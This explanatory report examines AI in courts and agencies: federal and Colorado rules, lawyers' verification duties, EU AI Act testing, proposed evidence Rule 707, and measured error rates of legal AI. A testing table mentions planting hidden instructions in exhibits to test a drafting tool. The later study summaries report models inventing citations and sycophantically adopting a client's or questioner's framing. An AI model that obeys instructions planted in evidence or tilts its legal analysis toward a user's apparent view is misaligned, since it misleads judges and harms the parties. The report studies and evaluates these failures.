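The Department of Veterans Affairs says a trained employee decides every disability claim, but critics doubt it has enough staff for a proper check. At a congressional hearing covered in FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*, Representative Nikki Budzinski pointed to the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. The department's inspector general also found that 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. FedScoop does not specify whether AI produced them. M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a faulty letter from such software can harm a veteran in the same way as one produced by AI without triggering any of the seven practices.

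Immigration courts are part of the Justice Department, not the independent judiciary, so the memorandum applies to them. They closed nearly 974,000 cases in the 2026 fiscal year, a record, according to EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs them. A risk assessment of an asylum seeker is presumptively high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for the decision. Machine translation is also presumptively high-impact if it directly informs a decision, which matters when an applicant's credibility depends on small differences between two accounts.

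The right to human review may offer less protection in immigration cases than it appears to on paper. The Justice Department can rely on its existing appeals body, the Board of Immigration Appeals, for that review, and the White House has cut the Board's membership by nearly half. In 2025 the Board sided with Homeland Security's lawyers in 97 percent of publicly posted cases, at least 30 percentage points above the average of the previous 16 years, according to NPR's *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy* (2026). Posted cases may not represent all appeals, and a Justice Department spokesperson told NPR that the decisions are straightforward readings of the statutes.

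Homeland Security officers also decide many asylum and citizenship applications. The department revised its AI directive in September 2026 and kept a ban on relying solely on AI output to refuse government benefits. But its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Because M-25-21 is government-wide policy, the officer cannot use the department's waiver to set aside the seven practices, but can use the separate waiver in M-25-21 itself.

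These requirements do not apply to the federal courts. M-25-21 takes its definition of "agency" from a statute that covers the executive branch and independent regulatory agencies, and the courts are a separate branch that sets its own policies. Bail and sentencing are on the memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses, but federal judges decide both, and the pretrial and probation officers who prepare risk scores for them work for the courts. The memorandum covers the Justice Department's prisons and prosecutors, but not state courts, where the burglar's case would normally be heard.

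### Colorado's law and the federal challenge

States can regulate private use of AI as well as their own. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which applied to "high-risk" systems that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions" about people. The act listed legal services alongside housing, jobs, lending and medical care, but it covered only decisions about whether a person gets a service, or at what price and on what terms. It would have applied to a legal aid office's software for screening applicants, but not to tools that judges use for drafting or lawyers use for research.

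Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the state attorney general promised not to enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repeals the act and, from 1 January 2027, replaces it with a narrower law on automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision.

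Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law no longer seems to cover legal services. The decisions that DLA Piper (2026) lists as covered concern education, employment, property, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. A landlord who rejects a rental applicant based on a software score therefore has duties under the law, while a court that uses AI to decide the same person's deposit claim does not. Those duties centre on notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). The new law drops the annual impact assessments and the general duty of reasonable care. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

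The start date could still move, because a challenge by the AI company x.AI was pending when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) appeared. A December 2025 executive order also set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws it considers unconstitutional or in conflict with federal law, according to Edwards (2026), in *White House AI Action Plan*. The order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court, or Congress has to pass a statute that overrides the states.

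### Lawyers' duty to verify

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure predates language models but applies to filings that contain errors from using them. Whoever signs a filing in a federal civil case, whether a lawyer or a party without one, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous case for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidentiary support or probably will have it after investigation. Someone who cites a case without checking that it exists has not made a reasonable inquiry, whether the citation came from a chatbot or a junior colleague.

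Ethics rules also apply outside federal civil cases. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies its model rules to generative AI, which produces text or other content. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it later summarises. But before filing anything in court, the lawyer must review the citations and legal analysis and correct any errors. The opinion is advisory, but state ethics rules, most of which follow the ABA's model, are binding, and state disciplinary authorities can suspend lawyers who break them.

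Courts and agencies are already penalizing lawyers for misusing AI. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended Mike Singh Sethi for six months in June 2026 over a brief with hallucinations and false statements about his use of AI. The immigration authorities then imposed a matching suspension, and the Board of Immigration Appeals made it a precedent in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026). According to AILA's *EOIR Policy Memorandum (PM 25-40) on Use of Generative AI* (2025), immigration courts neither prohibit generative AI nor require lawyers to disclose its use, although individual judges may issue their own orders.

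The debate in 2026 is over whether lawyers should also have to make a specific promise about AI or citations. On 28 May the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that anyone who signs a filing vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". EIN Presswire's *Supreme Court amends rules to address AI use in court filings* (2026) reports that the court wanted one statewide rule to replace local courts' differing orders. The next day Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposed adding the same words to Rule 11. Two judges in her district had issued their own AI orders within two months, according to National Law Review's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*. Her wording does not mention AI, so nobody would have to define the term or disclose using AI.

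In September, the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, proposed a more demanding rule that would require a human to independently verify AI-assisted filings, checking that every authority exists, that quotations are accurate and that the legal analysis is correct. National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) supports the proposal because it gives lawyers concrete steps and would catch real cases that AI has misdescribed. The article acknowledges that any effect on compliance is unproven. It also notes that lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether an analysis is correct, and that one proposed sanction, treating an argument as waived, would punish the client for the lawyer's failure.

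Opponents of certification think that lawyers already have a duty to verify their filings and that courts can already enforce it. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar certification in 2024. In February 2026 it used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify a brief produced with AI and for not being candid about it. A court can therefore punish such conduct without a new rule, but the case doesn't settle whether a certification would have made the lawyer check. The Fifth Circuit's notice rejecting the certification also cited the wrong rule. Reading the cited text would have exposed the error, though there is no evidence that AI caused it.

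Opponents of new AI rules are ahead at the national level, where the judiciary may shelve its wider project on them. Agenda papers for the federal civil procedure committee's meeting on 21 October 2026 recommended against an AI certification in Rule 11 because the present rule gives courts the tools they need, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Meanwhile, lawyers' obligations vary by courthouse. Judge Ernest Gonzalez in western Texas requires filers to certify that they have independently verified any filing created or edited with AI (Sawicki (2026), *Texas Federal Judge Requires Confirmation Of AI Checks*). Federal judges in Alexandria, Virginia, plan no AI orders but have warned lawyers who cite non-existent cases to expect sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026).

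## How reliability has to be shown

European and American law require proof of a legal tool's reliability at different times and from different people. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk tool has to show that it works well enough before any court uses it. In the United States, apart from duties such as those M-25-21 places on federal agencies, the question usually comes up when a party offers a tool's output as evidence and has to defend it against an opponent. The European approach can stop a bad drafting tool before it affects anyone, but it relies on the provider to assess its own product. In the American approach, the opponent has a strong incentive to find faults, but only output offered as evidence gets this scrutiny.

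### What the AI Act requires of the provider

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a documented process that the provider repeats for as long as the tool is in use. The provider lists the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, such as a judge signing drafts unread. It then reduces each risk by changing the design where feasible and otherwise by adding controls, and it warns and trains users about the risks that remain. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

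Article 9 also requires the provider to set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing the tool, and to test it against them before putting it on the market. A provider that ran the tests first and then chose a threshold its product met would break this rule, though an outsider could probably discover this only from dated records.

Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the tool, so a drafting tool for Portuguese courts needs Portuguese tenancy cases. Providers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, which can require sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*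 (2026). If a system involves no model training, the article applies only to its test data. It is unclear whether a company that buys a finished language model and trains nothing itself can rely on that exception.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the tool's life. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

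Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system that covers, among other things, who tests what and how often, how the company handles data, how it reports serious incidents and which managers are responsible for the results. A small firm's system can be simpler than a large one's.

### Testing the small-claims drafting tool

The Act sets no number for "appropriate" accuracy. A single figure would make little sense for tools as different as a reoffending score and a drafting program, and any figure would age quickly. The Act requires providers to take account of the state of the art, so the expected level should rise as tools improve. But without a number, the maker of the drafting tool in the deposit case has many decisions to make.

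| Possible failure | Test | What the provider must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a case that does not exist | Look up every citation in several hundred drafts | The highest rate it will accept |
| Citing a real case for something it does not support | Have lawyers read the cited passages | How loose a paraphrase may be |
| Awarding far more or less than a judge would | Compare with several judges' awards on the same files | How wide a range counts as correct |
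| Giving different results for the same file | Run each file many times | How much variation is tolerable |
| Missing an argument by someone without a lawyer | Include badly written and badly scanned claims | How many such files to use |
| Following instructions that a party has hidden in an exhibit | Plant such instructions in test files | Which attacks to try |

Suppose the provider decides that fewer than 1 percent of drafts may contain a fake citation. It runs the tool on closed files and finds none. How much that proves depends on the number of files, because a tool that fails 1 percent of the time will often get through a short test without a mistake. The chance that it gets through *n* drafts cleanly is

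0.99ⁿ

which drops below 5 percent only when *n* reaches 299. The provider therefore needs about 300 clean drafts before it can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. A hundred clean drafts would support only "below 3 percent".

The same arithmetic applies to each group of users. If 30 of the 300 files come from tenants who wrote their claims without a lawyer, finding no errors in them shows only that the error rate for such tenants is below about 10 percent. The provider should probably include far more of these files than their share of the caseload, since Article 10 requires representative data and Article 9 requires attention to vulnerable groups. An error rate of 1 percent is also not necessarily low, since a court system with 50,000 small claims a year would get 500 drafts with fake citations.

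The award is harder to test than the citations, because judges disagree about how much to award for a scratched kitchen floor. The provider could ask five judges to decide the same files and accept any draft whose award falls within their range. This test is most lenient where the law is least clear, since almost any draft passes if the five awards run from nothing to 900 euros. The provider could instead compare the drafts with actual court judgments, but then a tool that repeats the courts' mistakes would score well.

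All of this goes into the technical documentation, which the provider must write before the tool goes on the market. The provider describes the tool's intended purpose, the design choices and the origin of the data, and explains why the chosen metrics suit the tool. The documentation also includes the test logs and reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. The provider keeps the file for ten years.

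A court will normally see only the instructions, and the accuracy figures in them can mislead. One company might state 97 percent accuracy because 97 percent of its tool's citations exist, while a competitor reports 90 percent because it counts only citations that support the point. The second tool could well be better. The Act directs the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, which would make such figures comparable. Independent researchers have also measured the error rates of legal research tools, and their results are sometimes very different from what the vendors advertise.

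### Self-assessment and the CE mark

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the Act's requirements. For tools under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include both drafting tools for judges and reoffending scores, Article 43 prescribes internal control. Under this procedure, the provider checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and registers the system in the EU database.

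A CE mark on a drafting tool means that the provider has declared the tool compliant without an outside assessment, so a court would be wrong to treat it as independent certification. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience with product safety but less with the kinds of risk that AI poses.

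The Act relies on later enforcement to make providers comply. National authorities can demand the documentation, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of global annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The threat of fines is weaker when the provider is a justice ministry, because each member state decides whether and to what extent to fine its own public bodies. A provider that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment, so a vendor that replaces the language model inside its drafting tool may have to run the 300 files again.

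### What the court has to assess

Article 27 separately requires public bodies, including courts, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system and to notify the supervisory authority of the results. The court must describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, which people the tool will affect and how it could harm them. It must also explain how staff will oversee the tool and what the court will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

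For the deposit tool, the court might note that most tenants in its district appear without a lawyer and that many write in a second language, facts the provider may not know. But Article 27 doesn't require the court to measure accuracy, and it lets the court reuse earlier assessments, including the provider's own, in similar cases. A court could therefore complete the form by copying the provider's text, though a careful one would first run a few dozen of its own closed files through the tool.

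The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, so a private arbitration institution would probably not be covered. It takes effect at the same time as the other postponed duties because it belongs to the same part of the Act, as described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### European technical standards

Harmonised standards help explain the vague wording of Articles 9 to 15. The European Commission asks European standards organisations to write detailed technical specifications, then publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a published standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as compliant with the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026),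 the postponement to December 2027 gives the standards committee time to finish.

The Commission announced the first harmonised standard for the AI Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. A company can therefore show that it has good procedures for testing drafts before any harmonised standard exists for how accurate the drafts should be. Later standards may not settle that either, because a standard can specify how to measure accuracy without setting a minimum.

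The process for writing the standards is in dispute. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Legislators left the meaning of "appropriate" largely to these standards, so whoever writes them will influence which errors courts have to accept.

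### Rule 702 and expert witnesses

US federal courts usually examine reliability through the rules on expert witnesses. A lay witness reports what they saw or did, but an expert may give an opinion, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to decide whether that opinion is sound enough to admit. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. For example, a distributor suing a manufacturer for lost profits would have to show this for an economist who used an AI program to project the sales the distributor would have made.

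- The testimony must help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact. A projection does if jurors could not work it out themselves.
- It must rest on sufficient facts or data. Three years of sales records might be enough, but three weeks would not.
- It must come from reliable principles and methods. The economist could show how close the program came when tested on distributors whose later sales are known.
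- It must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The projection fails if the program counted a single government order as yearly income.

These conditions set no minimum accuracy either. The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which shaped the modern rule, lists the known or potential error rate among the things a judge may consider. The judge decides whether a rate is too high, and at least hears from someone arguing that it is.

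### The gap that Rule 707 would close

Suppose the distributor saves the economist's fee by having its bookkeeper print out the projection. The bookkeeper knows how to run the program but not whether it is reliable. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes Rule 702 as "not clearly applicable" here. The committee, chaired by federal judge Jesse Furman, drafts changes to the evidence rules. A party can also submit output with a written certificate of authenticity instead of a witness, but the certificate shows only that the printout came from the program. A projection like this one would usually have to satisfy only the rules on relevance and authenticity, without a hearing on reliability (National Law Review).

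The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it released for comment in August 2025. The draft would apply Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It would exempt simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. Committee members had voted eight to one to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

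After the comments came in, the committee preferred a redraft, which it discussed on 7 May 2026. The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and writes the four conditions into the rule itself. Most importantly, it adds that the party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee chose this over stricter versions that would have required an expert for admission in every case, or required one to testify at trial as well. The party offering the output must also give its opponent reasonable notice. The rule does not cover facts that a court can accept as beyond dispute, such as a distance on Google Maps.

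A note that would accompany the rule lists questions for the judge, several of which resemble the European requirements. The judge should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, much as Article 10 requires, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. Other questions go further than the AI Act does for legal tools, such as whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system and whether the opponent can get access to it, for example through a research licence.

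Under the note, a judge should in most cases find that an AI system has not met the standard if nobody can explain how it reaches its results. The party relying on the system can still succeed if an expert shows how the developer trained it and establishes, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Nobody can fully trace how a large language model arrives at a particular answer, so this exception could become the usual route for these models. The note does not specify how low the error rate must be.

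### Objections and delay

Of the 59 written comments submitted by the deadline, three supported the published draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected to the draft's breadth. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise advocacy group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, worried that location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit, would have to meet new requirements. The redraft's narrower wording addresses part of this criticism, but its definition of AI still includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for a human-defined purpose, which could cover an ordinary sales forecast in a spreadsheet.

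Others doubt that the problem exists. The Justice Department told the committee that it would prefer not to have Rule 707, because the concern that parties will offer AI evidence without an expert is still hypothetical and judges can already require one. A witness testified at a January 2026 hearing that a search of the case law had found no example involving generative AI (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

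Federal public defenders gave a different account. Nicole Owens, the chief defender in Idaho, told the committee that such evidence is already appearing in their cases. Owens said that an exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that this changes when a program searches the copy for patterns or relationships, because the program is then doing an analyst's job. The defenders' experience is compatible with the empty case-law search, because written decisions record disputes and a defence lawyer with no rule to invoke has less reason to start one. The American College of Trial Lawyers, an association of experienced courtroom lawyers, has endorsed Rule 707 as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts (American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

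Some critics fear that the rule would let in more bad evidence. Washington Legal Foundation argued that the published text would probably encourage unreliable AI output, since a party could read it as permission to do without an expert. Under the redraft, an expert may have to convince only the judge, and the jury could then see the output with nobody to cross-examine. The draft note admits this and suggests warning jurors that machines make mistakes. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks for corporate defendants, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the other side can meaningfully test such evidence at trial. But if the rule required an expert, a poor litigant might be unable to hire one, since experts on complex AI systems are expensive.

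In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts and practising lawyers before publishing the redraft. They met in Boston on 15 October, where panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts. The committee does not appear to have voted on Rule 707 there, and the rule could lapse if the judiciary shelves its AI project. Even before that meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. If the redraft is published in the summer of 2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029.

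### Tools outside the evidence rules

Even if the committee adopted Rule 707, it would not cover the software a judge uses, because the rule concerns evidence that a party offers. A judge who asks a research tool for precedents or has a program draft the judgment is not receiving evidence, so neither side gets notice or a hearing on the tool's reliability, and often neither knows that the judge used it. The only checks are the judge's own reading, any testing the court did before buying the tool, and an appeal. The AI Act, by contrast, requires a drafting tool of this kind to be tested in advance.

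Most risk scores also fall outside the evidence rules on reliability. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to sentencing or bail decisions, where judges see the scores. In federal court, the burglar could not use Rule 702 to challenge the score of 7. State courts have their own evidence rules, but they commonly make similar exceptions. Defendants have instead challenged the scores on constitutional due process grounds, most prominently in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*.

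### California's duty to validate pretrial scores

California, for example, requires testing by statute. Senate Bill 36, enacted in 2019, applies to pretrial services agencies, which assess defendants before trial and advise judges on release. An agency that uses a risk score must validate it at least every three years. Validation means using accepted scientific methods to measure how well the score predicts missed court dates and new offences, and whether it has a disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. The agency must publish the validation studies, the items in the score and the weight of each item.

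To validate a score, an agency follows released defendants until their cases end and compares what happened with what the score predicted. If the manual gives a risk band a 20 percent chance of a missed hearing and 35 percent of the people in it miss one, the score is wrong for that county, even if it worked well where the developer built it. The agency repeats the comparison for each group, because a score may be accurate overall only because it overstates the risk for women and understates it for men, and the two errors offset each other.

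Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court, and judges tend to detain the people with the highest scores. The method therefore provides the least evidence about the people the score harms most. The high-scoring defendants whom judges do release may also differ from the rest, for instance because they have a job or a family member willing to drive them to court.

California's statute sets no minimum accuracy, so a score with mediocre accuracy can pass validation and stay in use. The statute improves on both Rule 707 and the AI Act's self-assessment by making the results public. A defence lawyer in a bail hearing can cite the county's own study against the score, without a lawsuit or an expert. But the validation duty covers only pretrial tools, so a California judge could use an unvalidated language model to draft the bail order.

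## How often legal AI tools are wrong

Neither the AI Act nor Rule 702 sets a maximum error rate, so a court deciding how far to trust a tool has to look at measurements, but few exist. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says, "We know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems." Ho and his co-authors blame institutions more than technology. Good tests are expensive, the most useful files are confidential, and everyone who could run the tests, from developers to law firms, has their own incentives and limits.

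Published error rates also measure different things. A study that reports the share of answers containing any mistake will give a much higher figure than one that reports the share of citations that are fake, even for the same tool, because a single answer may contain a dozen citations.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

The best-known test, reported in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), is already dated. It covered Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, as they were in spring 2024. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a legal database for documents that resemble the question and writes an answer from them. The vendors advertised this as nearly eliminating hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

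The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 concerned rules that differ between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no proper support. Another grader, working only from the written rules, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade on 85 percent.

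| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered without a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI seems as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it left so many questions without a proper answer. Nearly half of its direct answers were hallucinated. The trick questions did not inflate the rates, since the tools were most accurate on those with a false premise.

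Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. A judge who clicked on the citation would have found a genuine decision, so a vendor can keep a promise about linked citations even when its tool misstates the law.

Searching for similar text works poorly in law because an overruled decision often resembles the one that replaced it. In one trial, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion using a legal test that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.

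These percentages shouldn't be applied to the products on sale now, because LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test and the underlying language models have changed several times. Repeating the study is also hard because vendors can refuse access. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool and agreed only after the researchers had published their first results.

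### Fake citations from newer models

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default free model of its time, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases.

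About 25 percent of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less well-known ones, so readers have more to check. The figures understate the problem because the researchers did not check whether the real cases supported the points made. But the requests imitated filings that had already got people into trouble, so error rates may be lower in ordinary drafting. The data end in 2025, and the models lawyers and judges use today could be better or worse.

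Even a low rate per citation adds up over a long document. Suppose each citation in a draft judgment has a 1 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, and the draft has 30 citations. The chance that it contains at least one false citation is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about one draft in four. At GPT-4o's 1.23 percent the figure would be 31 percent, and at GPT-5.1's rate it would be 87 percent. Real errors probably come in clusters, because a model with little material on an obscure point may invent several cases in a row. Fewer drafts would then contain a false citation, but the bad ones would contain more. Spot checks help less than they seem to. If one of the 30 citations is false, a judge who looks up three at random has a one in ten chance of finding it.

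Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It caught 84.4 percent of the false citations but missed nearly half of the wrong page references. Judging from its overall score, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It also found several genuine mistakes in briefs that lawyers had filed before language models were available.

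Lawyers may prefer AI work to human work when they can't see who wrote it. University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen US law professors wrote 40 questions for contracts courses and rated short answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI had written them. They rated the AI's answers higher. However, a high rating doesn't prove that an answer is right, and explaining settled doctrine to students is one of the easier tasks a court might give a model.

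### Questions that lean one way

In the deposit case, the judge could ask a model whether the landlord has proved damage, or ask it to confirm that the landlord has not. A reliable tool would reach the same view of the evidence either way. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested this for questions about whether a legal text covers a given situation. For one model, Llama-70B, negating a question that asked for agreement changed the share of "covered" answers by 44 percentage points. Further training to follow instructions did not reduce the shift, which was 46 points in that version. *FramingQA* (2026) found the same weakness in nine open models answering questions on law, medicine and finance. A model could score well on one wording and still change its answer when the wording hinted at what the user believed.

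*DLawBench* (2026) simulated consultations in which a model advises a client over several turns. The models tended to adopt the client's version of events and then use real legal knowledge to support it. Lawyers can accept some of this, since advocacy is part of their job, but not a model that hides the weak points of a case. The problem is worse for a judge, whose model would be working from briefs that are one-sided and written to sound authoritative.

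*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested AI models on legal and medical questions while adding increasing amounts of misleading material written in an authoritative style. Accuracy on the legal questions fell from 35.7 to 14.8 percent, a steeper drop than on the medical questions, where it fell from 65.2 to 50.5 percent. Larger models gained more from correct material but were also more easily misled by false material, so a court can't assume that a larger model will be harder to mislead.

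### The same question asked twice

AI models can give different answers to the same legal question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 federal appeals in which one of the judges had dissented. They had a model condense each case into the facts and the best argument for each side, changed the names, and asked three leading models who should win. They asked each model every question 20 times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

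Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A question counted as unstable if even one of 20 answers differed, and many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini had only one differing answer. Even one matters, though, because a party gets only one judgment. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found nothing unsound in either, because they differed only in the weight given to the arguments. The judge in the deposit case would see one well-reasoned draft and have no sign that a second run might have reached the opposite result.

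The companies don't disclose how they run their models, so it is uncertain why some randomness remains at a temperature setting of zero. One likely cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, which varies with the load on the servers.

The same models agreed with the actual court only 46 to 54 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The low rate partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers chose cases that had divided experienced judges and told the summarising model to present both sides with equal strength. The result does mean that on hard cases nobody can use the court's decision to show that a model is right.

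Newer models seem more consistent, at least on a different task. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models graded 15 answers from the Thai bar exam three times each. Claude 4.6 Opus gave practically identical marks each time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied a little. Fifteen answers is a small sample, and changing a grade by half a mark does less harm than changing which party wins a case. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports that when one model listed the legal issues in the same judgments twice, the lists overlapped by 78.3 percent on a standard measure. The model agreed with human experts to about the same extent.

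Judges are not perfectly consistent either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) matched similar past cases and found that most judges decided them the same way 60 to 80 percent of the time. Two different judges agreed about 50 percent of the time, and never much more than 60. The cases were similar but not identical, so some of the differences were surely justified, and these rates can't be compared directly with results from a test that repeats the same text. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites research in which juvenile sentences in Louisiana went up after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

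The same article gives a fairer comparison, on questions about what words mean. Three recent models differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, and a typical person differed from it by 21 to 23 points. So a model was about as good a guide to ordinary meaning as one person picked at random. But if many judges consulted the same model, its quirks would affect many cases, whereas the quirks of individual judges partly cancel out.

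### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had only the original court's decision to compare with. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared a model with judges who had decided the same simulated case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given that case to 31 US federal judges. It was an appeal based on a real war crimes prosecution at the Yugoslavia tribunal. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Under a strict view of law, only precedent should affect the judges' decisions.

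GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, much as law students had in the same experiment. The judges did nearly the reverse, and sympathy influenced them more than precedent did. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model into behaving more like a judge. According to their summary in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

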